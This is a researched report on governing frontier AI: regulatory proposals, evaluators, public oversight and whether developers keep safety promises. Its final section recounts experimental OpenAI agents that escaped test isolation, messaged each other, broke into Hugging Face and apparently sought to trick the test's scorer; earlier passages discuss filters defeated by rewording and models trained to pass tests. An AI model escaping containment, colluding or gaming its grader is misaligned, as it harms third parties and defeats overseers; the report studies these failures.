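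Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is a likely difficulty because at least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If this exemption applies, a developer could have a serious accident in the EU with an internal model and not have to explain it to the Commission. The Commission will have much more authority over companies' private testing than the rules on release suggest if its own reading prevails.

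Staffing is a more ordinary problem. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, such as how much computing power a developer used.

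### Anthropic's plan for a power to block

In the United States, the most detailed plan from a developer for stopping a dangerous model is the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. It would cover companies that develop models taking more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include a company that trains very powerful models but has not yet sold anything. It could otherwise escape most of the duties in California and New York, which depend on revenue.

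The duties concern the four areas of risk that Amodei wanted a law to target, which include cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer would test its models in each area and publish a system card when it released a significantly more capable model. Every six months it would publish a risk report covering all the models it offers to the public and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It would have 15 days to report an incident. Unlike the state laws, the framework counts the theft of a model as an incident even if nobody has been hurt.

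Within six months of the law passing, each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, test the most capable models, question staff, and publish a review stating whether it agreed with the company's account of the risk. Anthropic suggests a government agency could eventually take over this work.

A government agency would then look for four violations:

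1. The developer did not complete and publish the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

If the agency found a violation, it could seek a fine, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected it, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on who could use a model already in service. Anthropic presents these as options that could be combined, along with several limits on the agency, such as having to go to court.

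### One model from test to remedy

Anthropic's scheme would cover a hypothetical model called Heron, but SB 53 would not. Heron's developer earns $200 million a year and spends $1.5 billion on research. Training the model took 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below SB 53's threshold of 10^26.

The developer's tests show that Heron can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations. The developer adds a filter to block requests for this kind of help, judges the remaining risk low, and publishes a system card as it releases the model. At the next six-monthly risk report, the evaluator gets access to Heron and finds that a moderately skilled attacker can get past the filter in an afternoon. In its published review, the evaluator concludes that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

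This is the fourth violation. The agency seeks a fine and an order barring the developer from deploying its next model until it has fixed the filter. Because people are already using Heron, the agency also asks a court to limit access to a few hundred vetted customers. The developer builds a better filter, the evaluator fails to get past it, and the agency drops the restrictions.

In this sequence, the public has access to Heron for months before anyone outside the company judges it. Amodei wants governments to be able to block or reverse a release, but Anthropic's framework doesn't clearly require an evaluator to finish before a new model comes out. The ban it describes applies to further models. A legislature that wanted to stop the first dangerous model before it reached the public would have to add a rule that the evaluation be finished before release.

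Suppose the evaluator had found nothing wrong, but the agency's own engineers had. Under one of the limits Anthropic suggests, the agency could not act on its own view of the risk unless it showed that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. The limit protects developers from an official with a grudge, but it makes the evaluator's judgement close to final. The agency would in practice oversee the evaluators more than the developers, much like the body that audits the auditors in the proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

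### An evaluator that cannot block

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law eight days before Anthropic's. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, before public release. The requirement would start once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. This is stricter than Anthropic's framework in one respect, because it clearly requires testing before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

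If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) calls this the plan's weakest point, because the rule would bind developers least when the agency was busiest. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year and CAISI can finish 15 evaluations on time. Every year, five models would reach the public without a finished evaluation, and they would not necessarily be the safest five. Khan suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI runs late, instead of automatically allowing the release.

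Khan also sees a legitimate reason for the design, which is that it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. Publication and the threat of lawsuits may be enough to deal with most faults, but they are much weaker against a catastrophe, since a lawsuit cannot undo it.

The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override those that address the same risks. Khan warns that this could leave a gap, because Congress can cancel state laws in a day but CAISI would need years to develop the tests meant to replace them. In its June framework, Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures.

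Four months later Anthropic seemed to have changed its position. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

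The advocates have a point about the court test. The June framework made going to court one option among several and treated an imminent risk as a reason to let the agency act quickly. The leaked bill requires proof of imminent risk before the agency can act at all. Heron would probably not meet that requirement, because the evaluator showed that an attack was possible, not that anybody was about to carry one out.

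| Plan | Who examines the model | Can officials stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan, June 2026 | CAISI, before release | No |
| Leaked Anthropic bill, October 2026 | An evaluator without a licence | Only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | An independent evaluator, perhaps licensed or run by the government | Yes, after one of four violations, and perhaps only through a court |
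| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | A verification organisation with a government licence | Yes, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model after a referral |

All four depend on somebody being able to tell whether a model is dangerous. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, two of the main risks in OpenAI's plan, and that CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it assesses. She also questions the common assumption that private firms should do the assessments. Governments usually delegate inspections when there are too many to do themselves, but only about five companies are at the frontier. A public team might start work sooner and would not depend on developers' fees. The main obstacle is pay, since the few people who can do the work can earn much more at the companies they would examine.

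### The comparison with aviation

Amodei's model for a regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States and can ground them. Aircraft are useful, but they can kill hundreds of people at once and passengers cannot inspect them, so the FAA checks each design before it carries the public. The comparison works well for a regulator's powers but less well for its tests.

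The FAA expects any failure that would bring down an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a billion hours to test this, so engineers measure how often each part fails and calculate how often several would fail together. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The regulator can check the parts, the calculation and the assumption of independence. It can also have the manufacturer bend a wing under one and a half times the greatest load it should ever meet in service.

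An AI regulator cannot yet calculate how likely two safeguards are to fail together, as a regulator can for hydraulic systems. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests. If the misses were independent, only one dangerous request in 10,000 would get past both. But filters, unlike hydraulic systems, face attackers who will keep rewording a request until it gets through, and wording that fools one filter may well fool the other.

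Testing the whole model gives a weaker guarantee too. If an evaluator runs 10,000 realistic conversations and sees no dangerous behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A popular model might have 100 million conversations a day, and at that rate about 30,000 of them would include dangerous behaviour. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. That is a safe assumption about a wing, but training can teach a model to do well on tests in particular.

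Two further differences make AI models harder to certify than aircraft. After the FAA approves an airliner's design, the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes, whereas an AI developer may adjust a model's filters weekly, and customers connect the model to software the evaluator never saw. Investigators can also usually find out which part failed when an aircraft crashes, while researchers often cannot explain why a model did what it did.

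None of this shows that a regulator should wait. The United States began certifying aircraft in 1927, decades before anyone wrote a one-in-a-billion standard, and much of what the FAA knows came from investigating accidents. An AI regulator could begin with what it can measure, such as whether a model can break into a realistic copy of a company's network, how long its safeguards hold out against skilled attackers, and whether the developer keeps the weights secure. The regulator would have to say openly that passing these tests does not guarantee safety the way an aircraft certificate does. Learning from accidents, which in aviation killed hundreds of people at most, is also unacceptable if the first AI accident could be a catastrophe.

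### Filing before release in China

China already requires developers to satisfy officials before the public can use many models. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires the company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials have treated this filing requirement as an approval process. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public only after receiving clearance in August 2023. Officials can warn a company that breaks the rules or order it to correct the fault, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

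Unlike the FAA or Anthropic's imagined agency, Chinese officials chose something fairly easy to measure. The national cybersecurity standards committee's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) requires assessors to put at least 1,000 test questions to a model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The first group of risks it lists concerns political content, such as calls to overthrow the state. Officials can learn little from these tests about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

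The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they do not cover internal deployment. China's system shows that a government can make many companies wait for permission without shutting down their industry. It is weaker evidence that such a system reduces catastrophic risk, and it illustrates the risk that officials who control release can also control what a model may output.

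### Developers in other countries

A government can order a developer within its territory not to train, use or release a model, or it can keep a foreign developer's model out of its market. The United States and China can do both to frontier developers. The EU mostly has to rely on restricting access to its market, because the leading companies are elsewhere.

Banning an AI model protects a country's people much less than grounding an aircraft does. When China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did, Chinese passengers were immediately safer because the aircraft stopped flying there. But if the EU bars a model that helps people break into computers, a criminal in another country can still use it to attack a European hospital. The developer may change its model everywhere to avoid losing European customers, but it may also withdraw from Europe and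 keep offering the model elsewhere.

In the earlier example with five developers, a single overseer that can veto any of their releases reduces the chance of a harmful release from 58% to 9%. If it can veto releases from only three of them, the chance is about 34%, nearly all of it from the other two. On these figures, a national veto is still worth having, especially for a country where most of the developers are, but it leaves most of the world dependent on the decisions of a few governments.

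Several governments are therefore looking for an agreement. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

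The EU is pursuing a similar agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, writes that the Commission hopes the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections will make an agreement easier to reach. Amodei would start with a coalition of democracies that share chips and adopt compatible safety rules, and would make membership attractive enough that other countries eventually want to join. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have no veto.

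Governments would probably find it easiest to agree on disclosure, because they could share incident reports without accepting one another's judgement of which models are too dangerous. A shared power to block models would require each government to let foreign officials restrain its companies, and to have a way to verify that the others were restraining theirs.

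## The public as overseer

An evaluator can measure how often attackers get past a model's filter, but no test can show how many successful attacks people should accept in return for a more useful model. Advocates of public oversight think everyone affected by a widely used model should help decide this, as well as which values the model should follow.

Companies now answer both questions, and their answers differ. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on how his company's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" to get the benefits. The two companies have much the same evidence about risk, so they probably disagree at least partly about values. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

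In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that giving the choice to experts doesn't solve the problem. Data scientists and standards committees settle disputes by methods they already share, and people without the right qualifications cannot join in. The experts may also work out how to make a system fairer, for example in child protection, without asking whether anyone should use AI for that purpose at all.

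The public could oversee AI developers by electing the government that regulates them, taking part directly in decisions, or contesting a company's decisions afterward.

### Control through elections

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* favours indirect oversight because direct participation could be expensive, cumbersome and a heavy burden on citizens. Unlike panels, elections also let voters remove a government that ignores them.

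Voters choose a party for its whole programme, and AI is a small part of it. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that 1,502 registered voters surveyed in September 2026 ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. A legislator who ignored voters' views on AI would probably lose few votes. Many people also see no party to vote for on this issue. In a poll by the AP-NORC Center, 39% of American adults said they could trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

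### What polls can show

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace about right. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less.

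The polls are much less clear about who should regulate AI. People told Navigator Research that they most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry. Yet 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). The same person could give both answers by approving of an agency but preferring independent experts.

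Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises another poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A pause is more appealing when the question gives a good reason for it, and support would probably fall if the question mentioned delayed medicines or competition from China.

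The poll of registered voters is harder to interpret because of its sponsor's interests. A new group launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, commissioned it. Gold reports that voters in both parties wanted the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. Few people would side with the billionaires, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters would prefer a citizens' panel to a regulator. Half of these voters said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% in the AP-NORC poll later that month. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, so the rest presumably comes from the question's wording and whom the pollsters asked.

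Such polls can show a legislator that a law on AI would be popular. According to *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026), they give only broad indications of how people judge particular proposals. Respondents answer within seconds, usually without having seen any evidence about the risk.

### Panels and assemblies

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually select a small group by lot so that it resembles the population, give its members time to learn and question experts, and ask them for recommendations. Companies have tried looser versions to help write the rules for their models.

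In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained a model on rules they had gathered from 1,000 Americans. The political theorist Landemore recounts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of the model trained on Anthropic's own rules. But a small internal team, advised by a few outside experts and by Claude, wrote the new Claude constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. The company had asked 81,000 Claude users what they wanted from AI, according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), but that survey gave users no part in drafting the rules.

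OpenAI ran a larger exercise on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

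OpenAI's researchers, partly with the help of another model, turned these disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or as infeasible. OpenAI acknowledges that it chose the requests, that it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and that people judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model partly on data about human preferences, so some of the 80% agreement may come from that training rather than from the text of the Model Spec.

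Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a more deliberative exercise in November 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks for a user. Outside academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants met online in small groups and questioned experts. They were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial decisions, but were more open to it if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants opposed letting agents infer these norms from a person's location or language. Neither account names a product that any of the six companies changed as a result.

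Public authorities have used assemblies to decide how they themselves should use AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to advise the county government, spending about 25 hours each on the work. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. This suggests that ordinary people can agree on a complicated subject in a reasonable time. It is weaker evidence about public oversight of frontier developers, because the county was asking about decisions already in its power and had no competitors.

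### Contesting a decision afterwards

A panel can easily miss a problem that affects few people. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random panel of 40 has a 67% chance of including none of its members. A panel of 1,000 would include about ten of them, but the other 990 could outvote them. This is one reason Cohen and Suzor want people to be able to challenge a company's decisions outside any process the company runs.

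A public challenge to an AI system will probably fail unless people can organise, they have information that does not come from the company, and someone outside the company has power over the outcome. Suppose an employer's AI system keeps rejecting applicants who took time off work because of illness. Each applicant sees only their own rejection and has no reason to suspect a pattern. But a patients' group could compare hundreds of cases, outside researchers could test the system with invented applications, and a court or ombudsman could order a remedy. Like a lawsuit, such a challenge comes too late to prevent a catastrophe.

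### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta launched the Oversight Board in 2019 to hear challenges to Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms. The company pays for the Board but must obey its rulings on whether a post stays up. In one case, Meta removed a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams, then restored it after the Board ruled against the removal.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports that the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. The recommendations do not bind Meta. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part, but that figure does not show whether it adopted the most important ones.

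The Board's authority is therefore strongest over individual posts, where each decision has little effect on Meta, and it can only advise on the company's general rules. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* reports that a founding member of the Board publicly condemned Meta's decision to cut back content moderation, but the Board had no power to forbid it. A board with the same powers over Anthropic might order the company to give a particular security researcher access to Claude Mythos Preview, but it could only advise on whether to release the model to everyone.

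Members of the Board have a reason to think well of it, so their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise. Meta is still its only funder and chose many of its first members, although the Board now recruits its own. For an AI version, Yoshino and Lemos want funding that the company cannot take back, fixed terms, and members who can be removed only for good cause. The board would publish its reasons, and the company would have to respond publicly even to advice. Just Security's contributor would go further, having a whole industry pay into a common fund and letting the overseer act before harm occurs.

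A board also needs a standard that the company cannot rewrite. The Oversight Board relies on international human rights law, which covers free expression extensively but gives much less guidance on how large a risk of catastrophe a developer may take. An AI board would therefore have to get its standard for that risk from a legislature or perhaps a citizens' assembly.

### Objections to public participation

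The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections:

- The demand rests on weak grounds, because it does not respond to a real need for legitimacy.
- Wider participation duplicates the work of existing institutions.
- It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own.
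- The public can overlook moral problems and create new ones.
- Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

Himmelreich would instead make the agencies that already govern AI more democratic.

Anyone who accepts that private power over people's lives needs public authority will reject the first objection. The second is strong where a competent regulator exists, but no agency in the United States decides how a chatbot should discuss abortion, and many people would not want one to. The third is a strong objection to involving everyone in everything, but a weaker one to choosing people by lot, which DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, favours because it spreads the work over time. The fourth is a good reason to combine panels with rights to contest. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing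 AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means.

The public's lack of expertise is a more practical worry. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* addresses it by dividing the work into four tasks. The examples here use Heron, the imaginary model whose filter an evaluator defeated in an afternoon.

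| Task | Example | Should an assembly do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Set values and acceptable risk | Decide how hard it must be to misuse a model that can attack power stations | Yes |
| Diagnose a technical fault | Find out why Heron's filter failed | No, experts should |
| Respond to an emergency | Restrict access to Heron | No, but it can set limits on officials in advance |
| Review what institutions did | Judge whether officials acted within those limits | Yes |

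This division also answers most of the objection that assemblies are too slow, since they would work before or after an emergency. But values and technical facts are harder to separate than the table suggests. An assembly might decide that the yearly chance of a catastrophe must stay below one in a million, but no evaluator could measure a risk that small. Experts would have to turn that limit into a testable requirement, such as how long a filter must withstand a skilled attacker, and would make some of the value judgements themselves. Experts can also steer an assembly with the evidence they present, which is why Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants it to hear from competing experts.

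An assembly's sponsor may ignore its recommendations. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate spent months writing proposals that President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter", and the government later weakened or dropped many of them. A developer has even more freedom to do this because it faces no voters. A sponsor can limit this freedom somewhat by promising in advance to adopt each recommendation or explain publicly why it will not. A legislature could go further and make some of an assembly's decisions legally binding.

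### People abroad

An American election can change the rules for OpenAI and Anthropic, but most of the people their models affect cannot vote in it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks states are very unlikely to give foreigners a vote, but still regards them as the main way to enforce any rule. Companies can include foreigners more easily. OpenAI's panel had members in Kenya, India and Chile, though the company decided how much their views counted.

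In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a global citizens' assembly to help set the pace of AI development. The United States and China each fear that slowing down will help the other. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if developers bring them in and set the risk thresholds they use. They hope an assembly independent of both countries could.

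Organising a global assembly could take years, so Landemore would start by using chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of their users. Online discussions between people would follow, then national assemblies and finally the global one. She acknowledges that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that the models might flatten cultural differences when summarising the answers. The resulting principles would have no legal force. Landemore compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but which their critics can hold them to. She suggests that countries refusing to take part could lose access to shared safety research or favourable chip supplies. Governments and companies control both, so the assembly would depend on them to enforce its decisions.

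## Whether developers keep their own safety promises

Outside oversight would add much less if developers reliably restrained themselves. Several have promised to, by publishing safety frameworks, signing pledges at the White House, and giving boards, committees and trusts some authority over their executives. But a company can break such a promise, rewrite it before it becomes inconvenient, or keep it while something goes wrong that the promise didn't cover.

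### Who inside a company can stop a release

Most of the promises in a safety framework are conditional. If tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the developer promises to have certain safeguards ready before it releases the model. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the frameworks typically set no numerical limit on risk, unlike the rules in aviation and nuclear power. Someone at the company therefore has to judge whether a model is risky enough to require the safeguards.

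That person is usually an executive. At OpenAI, an employee group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive has made the final decision with the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. In both companies, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough are responsible for selling it or report to those who are.

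The founders of both companies meant their unusual ownership structures to protect against this. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business and appoints its directors. Replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release, and legal power may achieve little if the staff side with the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the employees threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within a week. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace directors who stood in his way.

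Most large companies also have an internal audit team, which checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers it is checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things such a team could examine at an AI developer. It could test a model and its filters, though the results go out of date quickly and testing can delay releases. It could check whether the company's monitoring would catch a theft or a misbehaving model. Or it could check whether warnings reach someone with the authority to act, which is cheaper and needs to be repeated less often.

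Internal auditors can see more than most outsiders, but they work for the company and cannot block anything themselves. They can only make it harder for a board to claim ignorance. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone inside or outside the companies was checking whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks.

### What the scorecards measure

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. In the best-known study of compliance, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric for the commitments and used it to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did best on labelling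 content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero here means that a company disclosed nothing that earned a mark. It may have guarded its weights well and kept the details private, which is sensible for security. But the finding suggests that voluntary promises work best when outsiders can see the results, as they can with a watermark, and don't have to take the company's word.

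The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned to slow AI development, published the newest broad scorecard, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Reviewers used public data and information from the companies to grade nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both a C). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

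These grades combine many things besides promise-keeping, and they measure little of what happens inside a company from day to day. OpenAI came first in risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Axios reported the results on 7 July 2026. The next day, models taking one of OpenAI's tests began the main part of their attack on another company.

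Nobody has yet published a systematic check of whether each developer does what its safety framework says. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the scarcity of such checks to how new most frameworks are, how little companies disclose, and the lack of standard outside audits. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could supply some of the evidence.

### Rewriting the promise

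Outsiders can at least compare successive versions of a framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. Zhu asked whether someone reading the company's own account of a revision would learn about each important change.

Companies failed to clearly announce 64% of important changes to their safety commitments, including 30% that they didn't mention at all. For example, a company that used to say it must bring in outside testers might now say that it may. Saying that outside testing is now optional would announce the change clearly, while saying only that it has updated its approach to outside testing would announce it partly. Among changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed them. Companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with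 52% of those that strengthened one.

The method tilts the count somewhat toward weakening, because Zhu counted a commitment as weaker if a revision strengthened it in one way and weakened it in another. A Claude model did the first round of classification, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, but no second person classified the entries independently. The companies also differ a good deal in how they disclose revisions. Since version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every alteration, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

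A developer can be open about changing a safety promise and still replace it with a weaker one. In 2023 Anthropic committed in its safety policy to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while rivals raced ahead would not help anyone.

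Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Many of the companies' employees accept Kaplan's premise. More than 1,200 people at leading developers signed a petition asking Washington to support an international way to slow AI down, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports. The signatories wrote that no company could stop on its own because of "intense competitive pressure".

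A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and it would hurt most when rivals keep going. If a company drops the promise for that reason, the public loses it when it is most likely to need it. A company may still have good reasons to revise its rules as it learns which ones matter, as Amodei has argued, and Kaplan may be right that a lone pause would achieve little. The employees' petition points to the obvious remedy, a rule that binds the rivals too.

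A weaker promise does not always lead to worse behaviour. Less than two months after Anthropic loosened its policy, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although the new policy did not require it to. The company showed real restraint, but nobody outside it could have counted on that beforehand.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of a developer's self-restraint happened during testing, before any decision about a release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. The model mainly responsible was an experimental one that the company never intended to release. Many copies of it were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

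About 1,200 AI agents exchanged messages and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could trick it.

The following account comes mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

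| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages, and agents reaching the internet, without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff on call traced it to the agents and decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team began repairing the affected system, without realising what the agents' behaviour meant; testing later resumed |
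| 8–13 July | Agents regained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, whose own staff detected and stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI said so publicly |

On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The company evidently did not know that it was asking about its own models.

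To its credit, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack a day after discovering it, and later published a 37-page report that admitted many mistakes. But the victim had already told the public about the break-in, so the case does not show whether OpenAI would have come forward if nobody else had noticed.

The warnings matter more for judging whether a company can police itself. Months before the attack, two employees emailed senior executives to say the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees spoke anonymously, but the Times had seen the messages. Some staff had been raising security concerns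 since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to a Reuters report published in Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

OpenAI also had much of the protection it needed, but it protected its products more strongly than its experiments with more dangerous models. It already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its employees' use of coding agents, but it had not turned the monitors on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, giving a model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT made it over 100 times less likely to attack the computer systems around it.

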